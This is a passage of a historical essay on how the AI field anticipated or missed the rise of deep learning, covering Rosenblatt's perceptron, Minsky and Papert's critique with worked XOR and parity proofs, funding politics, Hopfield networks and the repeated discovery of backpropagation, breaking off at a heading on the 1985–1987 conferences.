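# How the AI field anticipated or missed the rise of deep learning

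## What deep learning is and what there was to foresee

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training neural networks that have several layers between input and output. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training uses examples to set the strengths of the connections, so nobody has to write the rules the program follows. The main ideas date from the 1950s to the 1980s, and most researchers gave up on them twice before deep learning displaced most other approaches to AI after 2012. Only a few people had expected it to succeed.

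### Symbolic AI and other rivals

For decades the leading approach was symbolic AI, which programs intelligence as explicit rules and operations on symbols. *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three leaders of the neural-network camp, compares this approach with neural networks. In a symbolic program, a symbol has no inner structure and gets its meaning from its stated relations to other symbols. A neural network instead turns each word into a list of numbers. If the lists for Tuesday and Thursday are similar, what the network learns about one day carries over to the other.

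Writing rules for language took an enormous amount of work. "Time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" look alike but differ in grammar, and researchers in the 1970s reasoned that a program could tell them apart only if it knew that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. The historian Thomas Haigh uses this pair in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, to explain why AI researchers tried to encode so much knowledge by hand. In the same decade, a speech-recognition group at IBM under Fred Jelinek used statistics instead. Its programs estimated which word was likely to follow which from large bodies of text, including 100 million words of legal documents, and by 1984 they could transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand. The group did not use neural networks, so a researcher could favor data over rules without considering neural networks at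 all.

### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a network receives numbers from units in the previous layer, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. It then sends the result to the next layer. The connection strengths are the network's main parameters, the numbers that training can adjust. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units, because the task does not specify what they should represent.

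Training consists of repeated small corrections, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review of deep learning. The program takes a few examples, such as photographs with the right labels, and produces its own answers. A formula measures how far these are from the right answers and gives a single number, the error. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with a few more examples until the error stops falling.

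The hard part is finding that direction for a parameter deep inside the network, which affects the answer only through everything above it. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, built the calculation on the chain rule of school calculus. For a connection of strength w leading into an output unit, it reads:

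∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂x × ∂x/∂w

Here E is the error, x is the unit's total input and y is its output, and each fraction is the rate at which its top quantity changes with its bottom one. Suppose the unit puts out 0.5 where the right answer is 1, its curve has a slope of 0.25 at that point, and the signal along the connection is 2. If the error is half the squared difference, the product is −0.5 × 0.25 × 2, or −0.25. A slight increase in w lowers the error by about a quarter of that increase, so training raises w. For a unit one layer down, the method adds up the unit's effects on all the units it feeds, using numbers already calculated for them. The method repeats this layer by layer back to the input.

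One of the 1986 experiments shows why this is useful. Rumelhart and his co-authors took two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network had to complete facts of the form "Colin has aunt...". They trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it got the other four right. Its hidden units had learned categories that nobody had given it. One unit mainly separated English people from Italian ones, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family.

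Getting the four unseen facts right is an example of generalisation, the ability of a model to handle examples it was not trained on. A program can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them and still fail on new ones. Four facts about an artificial family are a very small test, and it was unclear for a long time whether such results would carry over to photographs or speech.

Photographs are hard to classify because two pictures of the same kind of object can differ more, pixel by pixel, than pictures of different kinds. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton give the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two pictures of Samoyeds in different poses may have almost nothing in common, while pictures of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may nearly match. Before deep learning, engineers dealt with this by designing features by hand, such as detectors for particular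 shapes, and training only a simple final step that used those features. A deep network learns the features too, typically edges in the first layer, then arrangements of edges, then parts of objects.

A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small set of parameters at every position. An edge detector learned in one corner of the picture therefore works everywhere else in the picture. Further layers merge neighbouring responses, so a small shift of the object has little effect. Such networks were much easier to train and generalised much better than networks that connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

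### From the perceptron to 2026

The approach changed its name as its fortunes changed. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) lists cybernetics from the 1940s to the 1960s, connectionism in the 1980s and 1990s, and deep learning from 2006. Anyone looking for early predictions has to search under all three. The main dates are these:

- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, presents the perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of trainable connections. His machine, the Mark I, had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable parameters.
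- 1969 to the early 1980s: Mainstream AI drops neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish a book on the limits of a single layer. This is the first period of neglect.
- 1986: The backpropagation paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams sets off a revival. The method already had several inventors. The course slides of Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, credit a linear version to Bryson and Ho in 1969 and list Paul Werbos in 1974 and David Parker and Yann LeCun in 1985.
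- Mid-1990s to 2012: Machine-learning researchers turn to other methods, above all support vector machines, which have a single trainable layer and a strong mathematical theory. This is the second period of neglect.
- 2012: A convolutional network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest, almost halving the error rate of the best competing methods. Computer-vision researchers switch within a short time.
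- December 2026: The leading general-purpose AI systems, which converse, write software and prove mathematical theorems, are deep neural networks.

The two periods of neglect have no exact start or end, and work on neural networks never stopped completely in either. LeCun and his co-authors say machine learning had "largely forsaken" neural networks in the late 1990s, but at that time a document reader built around a convolutional network was handling over 10% of the cheques in the United States. It is also unclear who belonged to "the AI field". Many neural-network researchers worked in engineering or psychology departments and preferred the label "machine learning". Haigh notes that when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

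### Four things a person could have foreseen

Foreseeing the rise of deep learning could mean several things. A person in 1960 or 2000 could have thought neural networks were worth pursuing without expecting them to beat their rivals, or expected them to win without knowing when. Predicting what data, computing power and techniques they would need to succeed was a separate problem. People have been right about one of these questions and badly wrong about another.

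Rosenblatt was right that the approach deserved work but wrong about the timing. In the summer issue of his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) declared that a new field of research had come of age. He expected perceptrons to read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and to translate speech automatically one stage later. He warned that practical applications would not come at once, but he gave "two years or ten years" for the next stage, which was to include work on speech and human faces. Commercial cheque-reading machines began using the Bell Labs networks in 1996, and neural-network speech recognition reached Android phones by 2012. He was half right about what the machine would need. He saw that the units had to become far cheaper, but he thought that "an amazingly small number of units" could already do sophisticated things.

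The researchers who revived deep networks around 2006 had the opposite problem. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Geoffrey Hinton never stopped believing that neural networks could outperform other methods, and he was right. His group and its allies got deep networks to work with a technique called pre-training, in which each layer first learns, without labels, to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, and backpropagation then adjusts the whole network. Whether the 2006 group was wrong about what deep learning needed depends partly on when one judges them. In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton acknowledged that pre-training had turned out to be necessary only for small data sets. In 2021, they called it very important again because it let language models learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text.

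In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton described a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, and also that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. The theory had not arrived by 2000, but Jackel was right to take the networks seriously, and people were still using them in 2005. Vapnik's second bet was still a reasonable forecast of what would be popular, since by Hinton's account most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s.

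Fei-Fei Li was right that vision programs needed far more data than anyone was giving them, but she did not foresee which method would benefit. In 2007 Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton, began assembling ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Her plan did not involve neural networks, and she was incredulous when one won her ImageNet contest in 2012. She later wrote that most of her colleagues had seen the neural network as "a dusty artifact". Similarly, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was not thinking specifically of AI when he opened its graphics processors to general scientific computing in 2006.

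### Dated statements and later recollections

Li's remark about the artifact comes from a memoir published long after the event, whereas the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet was written before anyone knew the outcome. Such early statements are better evidence of what people foresaw than later recollections, because people who know the outcome can easily remember having been surer, or more alone, than they were. Hindsight also changes histories. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) points out that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have emphasized theorem proving, expert systems and heuristic search. Schmidhuber is himself a neural-network pioneer and has a stake in what the newer histories say.

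Hinton's lecture contains both kinds of evidence. The bet is a document from 1995 (known here through Hinton's retelling), and it shows what two well-informed people were willing to bet would happen. The lecture also attributes the failure in the 1990s to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small. Hinton made that diagnosis in 2012, as the leader of the side that had won. It may well be correct, but it doesn't show that anyone knew this in 1995.

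LeCun and his co-authors recall that by the late 1990s researchers commonly thought training would get trapped in poor local minima, which are parameter settings that no small change can improve, although much better settings exist elsewhere. About a decade earlier, the 1986 paper had already reported that a network "very rarely gets stuck" in poor local minima. Its authors had met the problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and found that adding a few more opened a way around it. They had no proof and their networks were tiny, so a sceptic could reasonably have wanted more evidence.

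Statements made at the time can also be biased. Rosenblatt was writing about a Navy-funded project in his employer's magazine, so his enthusiasm needs some discounting. Recollections, meanwhile, are often the only record of unpublished opinions. No Starch Press' *How AI Works* recalls that its author's introduction to AI in the late 1980s was entirely symbolic and that neural networks "were thought inferior". That may be an accurate memory of one classroom, but it would be a poor guide to the whole period. In 1994 Haigh, then a student at Manchester, co-wrote a profile of the university's AI group, whose professor named neural networks as the most recent of the field's three "islands of success". Rereading the profile decades later, Haigh was startled to find neural networks described as new.

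## How neural networks were first rejected

Neural networks could still look new in 1994 because most AI researchers had dropped them in the late 1960s, after a dispute over Rosenblatt's perceptron. Much of the evidence comes from *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis for which Olazaran interviewed people on both sides about twenty years later. The interviews suggest that the main research groups were in trouble well before Minsky and Papert published their book on perceptrons in 1969. The decline therefore seems to have been slower and messier than in the popular account, in which everyone gave up because the book proved that a perceptron could not learn a simple logical function.

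### Rosenblatt's machine and the claims made for it

Between the Mark I's camera and its eight output units stood 512 "association units". Fixed, random wiring linked each of them to as many as 40 of the camera's pixels. Only the connections running to the output units could change. After each picture, Rosenblatt's rule corrected those connections as follows:

new w = old w + η × (t − o) × v

Here w is the strength of a connection, t is the correct output (0 or 1), o is the machine's actual output, v is the signal the connection carried, and η is a small positive number. If the machine outputs 0 when the correct output is 1, the rule strengthens every connection that carried a signal. It weakens those connections in the opposite case and changes nothing when the output is correct.

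In 1960 Rosenblatt published a theorem that if any setting of the trainable connections solves a task, this rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky, who at first did not believe it, later spoke of his "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt's guess. But the theorem does not apply to tasks that no setting can solve, and much of the dispute was about how serious that limitation was.

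The Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt's perceptron, announced it at a press event in Washington in July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer and showed it 100 squares, each on the left or right of its field of view. It identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration gave no evidence that it would do so. The perceptron sorted pictures by how much they overlapped on its sensors, so it could learn left from right without recognising that all the squares had the same shape. Jack Cowan, a neural-network researcher of the period, recalled that it could not even tell a circle from a triangle, although Rosenblatt had said it could (quoted in Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections*, 2020).

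Rosenblatt blamed the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He was partly responsible himself, because he had written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas. In his technical book of 1962, however, he was frank about its limits and listed fifteen open problems, including the lack of an efficient way to train any connections before the last layer. He was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising spatial relations, such as one object being inside another. His critics' best-known theorems, published seven years later, dealt with some of the same problems.

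### The campaign against perceptrons

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school, and Minsky had built an early neural-network machine before turning to symbolic AI. The two argued publicly at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In a 1961 survey, Minsky wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could probably never learn to recognise a category such as figures made of two separate parts.

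Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had studied learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget, joined Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963. Olazaran dates their decision to write a book to about that time. Minsky placed the start nearer 1965, when, he told Olazaran, the perceptron groups "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although work on the existing ones was making no progress.

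Money was a motive for the critics too. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" and to believing that funds and effort were being wasted on practical applications of neural networks. But he said that most of the motivation came from a wish to work out rigorously which tasks suited which machines. Papert wrote this after neural networks had come back into fashion, when he had a reason to soften the story. *Perceptrons* partly supports his account, since it also contains many results about what perceptrons can do. For example, it shows that a small perceptron with suitably chosen association units can tell triangles from squares.

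### The XOR problem

The simple logical function in the popular story is "exclusive or", or XOR. Its answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit receives the inputs x₁ and x₂ through connections of strength w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least θ, its threshold. To compute XOR it must satisfy four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 < θ.
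- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Because θ is positive, 2θ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No values of w₁, w₂ and θ satisfy every line, so training cannot find any.

Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. Unit A fires if at least one input is on, unit B fires only if both are on, and the output unit fires if A is on and B is off:

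| x₁ | x₂ | A: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 | B: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 | Output: A − B ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers knew all this long before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to show how little a single layer could do, and noted that several layers could compute any logical function. But Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

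### The stronger results in the book

XOR alone would not have troubled Rosenblatt much, because his perceptron already had a layer of association units. These were fixed rather than trained, but one that happened to work like unit B would make XOR easy. Minsky and Papert therefore asked the harder question of how many pixels an association unit has to see. They called the largest number of pixels feeding any one association unit the "order" of the perceptron. The design's appeal was that many units, each looking at a small part of the picture, could reach a decision together, and it would lose that appeal if the order had to grow with the picture.

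Their cleanest result concerns parity, the question of whether the number of pixels that are on is odd or even. XOR is parity for two pixels. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, a reworking of the book's mathematics, sets out the proof that parity on n pixels needs order n, which means that at least one association unit must see the entire picture. It goes roughly like this:

1. Shuffling the pixels does not change how many are on. One can therefore average the connection strengths over all possible shuffles, and the machine will still give the right answers.
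2. After averaging, the total arriving at the output unit depends only on t, the number of pixels that are on. It is a polynomial in t, and its degree is no higher than the order of the perceptron.
3. For parity, the total has to be below the threshold when t is 0, above it when t is 1, below it when t is 2, and so on up to n. It therefore crosses the threshold n times.
4. A polynomial of degree less than n cannot cross a level n times, so the order must be at least n.

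For two pixels, the polynomial 2t − t² distinguishes odd from even counts, with values 0, 1 and 0. For the Mark I's 400 pixels, some association unit would have to see all 400, ten times the maximum its wiring allowed. By Liu's bound, a machine of this averaged kind would also need a connection strength of at least 2³⁹⁹, a number with 121 digits, to keep odd and even totals at least 1 apart.

Another result concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. The argument uses a broken figure so long that no association unit covers both ends. A certain change at the left end joins the figure up, and so does a certain change at the right end, but making both changes breaks it again. Since no unit covers both ends, the effects of the changes add up. To classify the joined figures correctly, either change alone must lift the total over the threshold. Both together then lift it further,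 so the machine wrongly classifies the broken figure as connected. This is the XOR contradiction again, with the ends of the figure in place of the two inputs. Minsky and Papert then showed that a short step-by-step program could decide connectedness while storing only two positions in the picture. That comparison favoured the ordinary digital computer, the main tool of symbolic AI.

All these proofs are about machines with one trainable layer. The book has no theorem about deeper machines, only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Minsky and Papert said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and that someone might still find a powerful learning theorem for several layers. Many readers nevertheless thought the book had proved the conjecture.

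In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011, Minsky still maintained that machines which only pass signals from layer to layer could not learn to count the objects in a picture. He called it a "false rumor" that a new training method had removed the limits. For parity, at least, extra layers do remove the limit on what a network can compute. A tree of 399 copies of the XOR network above, each combining two pixels or two earlier results, computes the parity of 400 pixels with no unit receiving more than two connections. Learning such an arrangement from examples is harder, and the sceptics had a stronger case there. Papert pointed out that a network in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the connectionists' manifesto of the 1980s, had needed 2,232 training steps to learn XOR alone.

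### Olazaran's account of closure

The theorems left the question of deeper networks open, but the field behaved as if it were settled. Olazaran explains this with an idea from the sociology of science called closure, the point at which a community treats a controversy as settled. On this view, the evidence in a dispute can always support more than one reading, and the community accepts the one with more allies and resources behind it.

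Some neural-network researchers questioned how much the limits proved in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* mattered. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, argued in a 1970 review that failing at parity was hardly a defect in a model of human perception, since people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, since perceptron researchers were more interested in machines with several layers and feedback. Bernard Widrow, a Stanford engineer who had built neural networks, told Olazaran that what Minsky and Papert had proved impossible was "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had been studying.

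These replies changed little. Block was asking for patience with an approach that few laboratories still pursued, while symbolic AI had working programs, the best computers and a rich sponsor, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, according to an estimate by the historian James Fleck that Olazaran cites. Most of this money went to a few centres, above all MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA awarded it without formal competitive review.

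Rosenblatt depended on funding from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, recalled that ONR gave $40,000 or $50,000, presumably per project, when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969, partly because he was offering science and no large practical benefit. The size of the funding gap is uncertain. At a memorial tribute in 1971, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in grants. That figure may cover much more than perceptrons, since Rosenblatt also studied memory in rats and ways of detecting distant planets. Both figures come from memory rather than from financial records.

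In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) re-examined the standard account, in which the book *Perceptrons* had shown the whole neural network approach to be hopeless. Olazaran attributed this account to symbolic AI's need to establish itself as a legitimate field. As evidence of such a need, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses in 1976 as support for their own approach.

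In his thesis, Olazaran goes further and argues that technical superiority cannot explain the closure of a controversy, because closure decides which side counts as superior. His interviews make this hard to accept in full, since several people told him they had left the field because they could not get their machines to work. The weaker claim is convincing: nothing in the theorems justified giving up on deeper networks, and researchers treated a conjecture as a finding because few people were left to contest it.

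### The case against blaming the book

Widrow's group had a good rule for training one layer and spent years looking for one that could train two. He told Olazaran that they had tried repeatedly, and gave their failure as a reason for leaving neural networks. By about 1965 or 1966 the single-layer rule was working well in antennas that could tune out interference, so Widrow moved to that kind of work. The rule was later used in telephone modems.

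At the Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's team built Minos, a machine with 6,600 adjustable connections. In one early test, it had to sort 75 slides of map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it still made about five mistakes per pass, even though it was being tested on the same slides it was training on. The test ended when the projector broke. Army funding ran out in 1966. The team hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the main programming language of symbolic AI, and with ARPA's support they built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions using symbols.

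Both groups were stuck on the problem that Hawkins had described in 1961, partly because of the units they used. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, but those of the 1960s jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A slight change to a connection in an early layer usually had no effect on the answer, so it did not show which way to adjust that connection.

Hardware was another obstacle. Each adjustable connection in the Mark I was a small electric motor turning a dial, and the full set filled a room. Widrow's group used electroplated resistors about a centimetre long, and SRI used magnetic cores. Simulating a network on a digital computer would have been easier, but SRI did not get a computer until June 1964, when its project was nearly over. More money might not have rescued the approach. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's grant at ONR, thought a large perceptron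 would have been "pointless" with the technology of the time.

The book cannot have caused these laboratories to change direction, because they had done so about three years before it appeared. Minsky may still have contributed to the change, since he had been making the same arguments in public since the late 1950s and had advised SRI as a consultant on a couple of occasions. Rosen told Olazaran that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Others in symbolic AI had also dismissed the approach early. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the most important collection of early AI papers, because they considered progress in the area "barely discernible".

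The book probably had more effect on people who had not yet entered the field. Minsky boasted in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, that it "put a stop to those", and that no significant one appeared for the next ten years. He exaggerated, since a few researchers carried on. But a student choosing a subject in 1970 would have found a book of impressive theorems against neural networks and hardly anyone arguing the other side. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron called Tobermory, which was supposed to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

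### AI as a whole kept growing

Another possible explanation is that neural networks lost support along with the rest of AI. Many histories describe a first "AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980, when disappointed governments supposedly cut off funding for the whole field. If they did, the neglect of neural networks would need no special explanation.

Haigh disputes this in the Communications of the ACM article, citing the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst of the winter, it had 3,500. The parent society grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, so AI was becoming a larger part of computing. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977.

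Membership of an interest group measures interest, not money or jobs. Haigh allows that funding may have tightened at the few laboratories that depended on large military contracts, whose researchers later wrote the memoirs. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse. AI seems to have expanded through the 1970s without neural networks, and the name "artificial intelligence" came to mean only symbolic work. Haigh says in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, that by the early 1980s the leading textbooks no longer mentioned connectionism.

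Neural networks were also neglected more in the United States than in Britain. Accounts of the AI winter usually begin with a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill opposed trying to build a general science of machine intelligence, but he endorsed using computers to study how the brain works. His report gave this research, which included neural networks, as much attention as it gave symbolic AI.

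## Who kept the work going from 1970 to 1995, and who paid

By 1971 neural networks had lost most of their support in American AI laboratories, but a few people elsewhere kept working on them. Olazaran names twelve who were active in the 1970s, seven of them in Europe or Japan, and says his list is not exhaustive. Most studied the brain or human memory rather than trying to build intelligent machines. Few worked in computer science departments, and many hardly knew one another.

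### Isolated work in the 1970s

Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician who began studying neural networks in the late 1960s, taught at MIT until 1975. He later recalled Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his results. Others moved away from the subject, including David Marr, who published neural models of the brain between 1969 and 1971 and then became a leading figure in symbolic computer vision. He had decided that describing neurons was not enough without an account of the task they performed.

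Researchers in Europe were less isolated. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve fibres running between two sheets of cells could arrange themselves into an orderly map. Teuvo Kohonen, in Finland, drew on their idea for his 1982 learning method, which needs no labels and places similar inputs close together on a grid.

In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari worked on the mathematics of neural networks at the University of Tokyo, and Kunihiko Fukushima designed networks for vision at the laboratories of NHK, the public broadcaster. Schmidhuber's history of the field traces the convolutional network's layout to a design Fukushima published in 1979, though Fukushima did not train it with backpropagation.

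Schmidhuber also credits Alexey Ivakhnenko, who worked in Kyiv in the Soviet Union, with training networks of several layers from 1965, four years before Minsky and Papert's book. Widrow's group at Stanford was then failing to train networks of two layers. Ivakhnenko's method was a partial solution to the problem that had stopped the American groups. It fitted one layer at a time by regression, a standard statistical method, and used separate examples to decide which units to keep. By 1971 he had described a network with eight layers.

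### The San Diego group

In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson, who modelled human memory, organised a small conference in La Jolla, California. Anderson told Olazaran that "people were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". In 1981 a group formed around the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland at the Institute for Cognitive Science of the University of California, San Diego, to study what it called "parallel distributed processing". Members included the linguist Jeffrey Elman and Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. A slightly wider circle met about once a year from 1981 to 1984. Jerome Feldman, one of the few conventional computer scientists in it, remembered it as "a small kind of revolutionary cell".

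Some of the group had started with the symbolic approach. Around 1970 Rumelhart had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and a collection of symbolic work edited by Minsky, and his own research had followed the symbolic work. He turned away from that approach after struggling to explain how people use schemas, which are stored outlines of familiar situations. His colleague Donald Norman wanted a model of the mind that, like people but unlike most symbolic programs, could cope with missing or false information and would get worse only gradually when damaged.

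Feldman and Dana Ballard offered a more general argument in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a face in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. AI programs of the period needed millions. The brain must therefore be doing many things at once. This is a good argument for parallel processing, but it doesn't show that a network could learn such abilities from examples.

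The group's technical reports show who paid for its work. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), the longer account of backpropagation that preceded the 1986 article, acknowledges on its title page a contract with the Personnel and Training Research Programs of the Office of Naval Research. It also acknowledges grants from the System Development Foundation in California. The same Navy office paid for the Carnegie Mellon experiments reported in *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton, 1986). These acknowledgements don't include amounts, but they date from the time of the work, so they don't depend on anyone's memory.

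### Hopfield and the physicists

John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, came to neural networks through a series of neuroscience meetings at MIT in the late 1970s, where he saw "a desperate need for theory". In 1982 he offered a theory that used the mathematics of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which each atom pushes others to point the same way as itself or the opposite way.

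In a simple version of Hopfield's network, each unit has the value +1 or −1, and the connection between two units has the same strength in both directions. The whole network has an energy:

E = − (sum over all pairs of units) w × s₁ × s₂

Here w is the strength of the connection between two units, and s₁ and s₂ are the units' values. Storing a pattern means setting each connection to the product of the two values it joins. For the pattern +1, +1, −1, the connection between the first two units is +1 and the other two are −1, so the pattern's energy is −3.

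Suppose someone gives the network a damaged copy, +1, +1, +1, which has an energy of +1. The third unit adds up the signals from its neighbours, gets −2, and switches to −1 to match the sign. This restores the pattern and brings the energy back to −3. Each such switch lowers the energy, so the network must eventually settle. It can store several patterns, about 150 in a network of 1,000 units by Hopfield's estimate. It can recall one from a fragment, but it may settle on the wrong pattern.

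Hopfield's network had no hidden units and could not have learned to recognise photographs. Its larger effect may have been on recruitment. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who ran a neural-network company, estimated that Hopfield and his early converts had brought in about a third of the people working in the field by the beginning of 1986. Olazaran argues that the new results, not Hopfield's reputation, attracted physicists, but Hopfield told him that the two were hard to separate. In 1981 Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker had circulated a report showing that networks with symmetric connections have an energy, and it attracted far less attention than Hopfield's work, which suggests that reputation mattered.

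Hinton, David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski extended the idea with the Boltzmann machine, published in 1985. They added hidden units and made every unit switch at random, with probabilities that depended on the energy, which gave them a way to train the hidden units. Unlike backpropagation, the method required symmetric connections and two rounds of settling, in different phases, for each correction.

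### The repeated discovery of backpropagation

Backpropagation finds how every parameter in a network affects the error in a single backward pass, which takes little more computation than an ordinary run. Changing the parameters one at a time would take a thousand runs for a network with a thousand parameters. Anyone who needed to tune a large system had a reason to look for such a method.

Control engineers, who calculate how to steer machines such as rockets, were using close relatives of backpropagation by the 1960s. LeCun later said that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with discovering it. In his history, Schmidhuber credits the modern form to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who published it in 1970. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in a computer program and did not apply the method to neural networks.

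Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, took the idea of training neural networks by backpropagation to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, after his thesis committee told him to consult someone reputable. Werbos recalled that Minsky called it unpromising. Minsky's memory partly supports this. While answering a question about funding, he told Olazaran that someone had once thought of backpropagation, and he agreed at once when Olazaran suggested Werbos. He still considered it "not a good discovery", because it learned slowly and might get stuck. Werbos used the method in his 1974 thesis to predict nationalism, a subject suggested by the political scientist Karl Deutsch.

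Werbos tried again in 1981, when he asked the mathematician Charles Smith, whom he was working under at MIT, to support a project on training neural networks. Werbos recalled that Smith thought the idea could work but told him, "you are not the right person, you are a civil servant". Smith then went to the System Development Foundation, which helped fund the San Diego group. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached the group informally, but Rumelhart firmly denied it.

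By 1985 David Parker in the United States and LeCun in France had worked out similar methods, and Rumelhart and colleagues credited both in their report. Yet only the version from Rumelhart's San Diego group spread widely. One reason is that it came with experiments on problems the critics had made famous. The group trained networks on XOR, parity, adding numbers and telling a T from a C. It presented its reassuring result on local minima as its main experimental finding. Werbos, by contrast, had offered a method and an argument that it would work.

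The San Diego researchers also had an audience. They had been meeting allies for years, and their two-volume 1986 book became the standard introduction for newcomers. LeCun partly accepted this explanation, writing in 1988 that the algorithm was old but its interpretation for connectionist systems was new.

Minsky and Papert disagreed about whether slow computers had caused the delay. Minsky said that the machines of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert said that anybody could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding, but that it would have made no difference because nobody would have noticed. Papert was probably right about experiments as small as the family trees, which used 104 facts. Computing power is therefore a poor explanation for the delay in finding and accepting the method, though we can't infer much from this about when the method could have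 handled photographs.

Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg soon gave a more striking demonstration. They used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a network that converted English text into speech sounds. It was 95% accurate on its training text and 78% accurate on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program that used hand-written rules, did better, but NETtalk's admirers pointed out that DECtalk had taken about 15 years to develop and NETtalk only a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, replied that the comparable part of DECtalk had taken three years.

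### The conferences of 1985 to 1987

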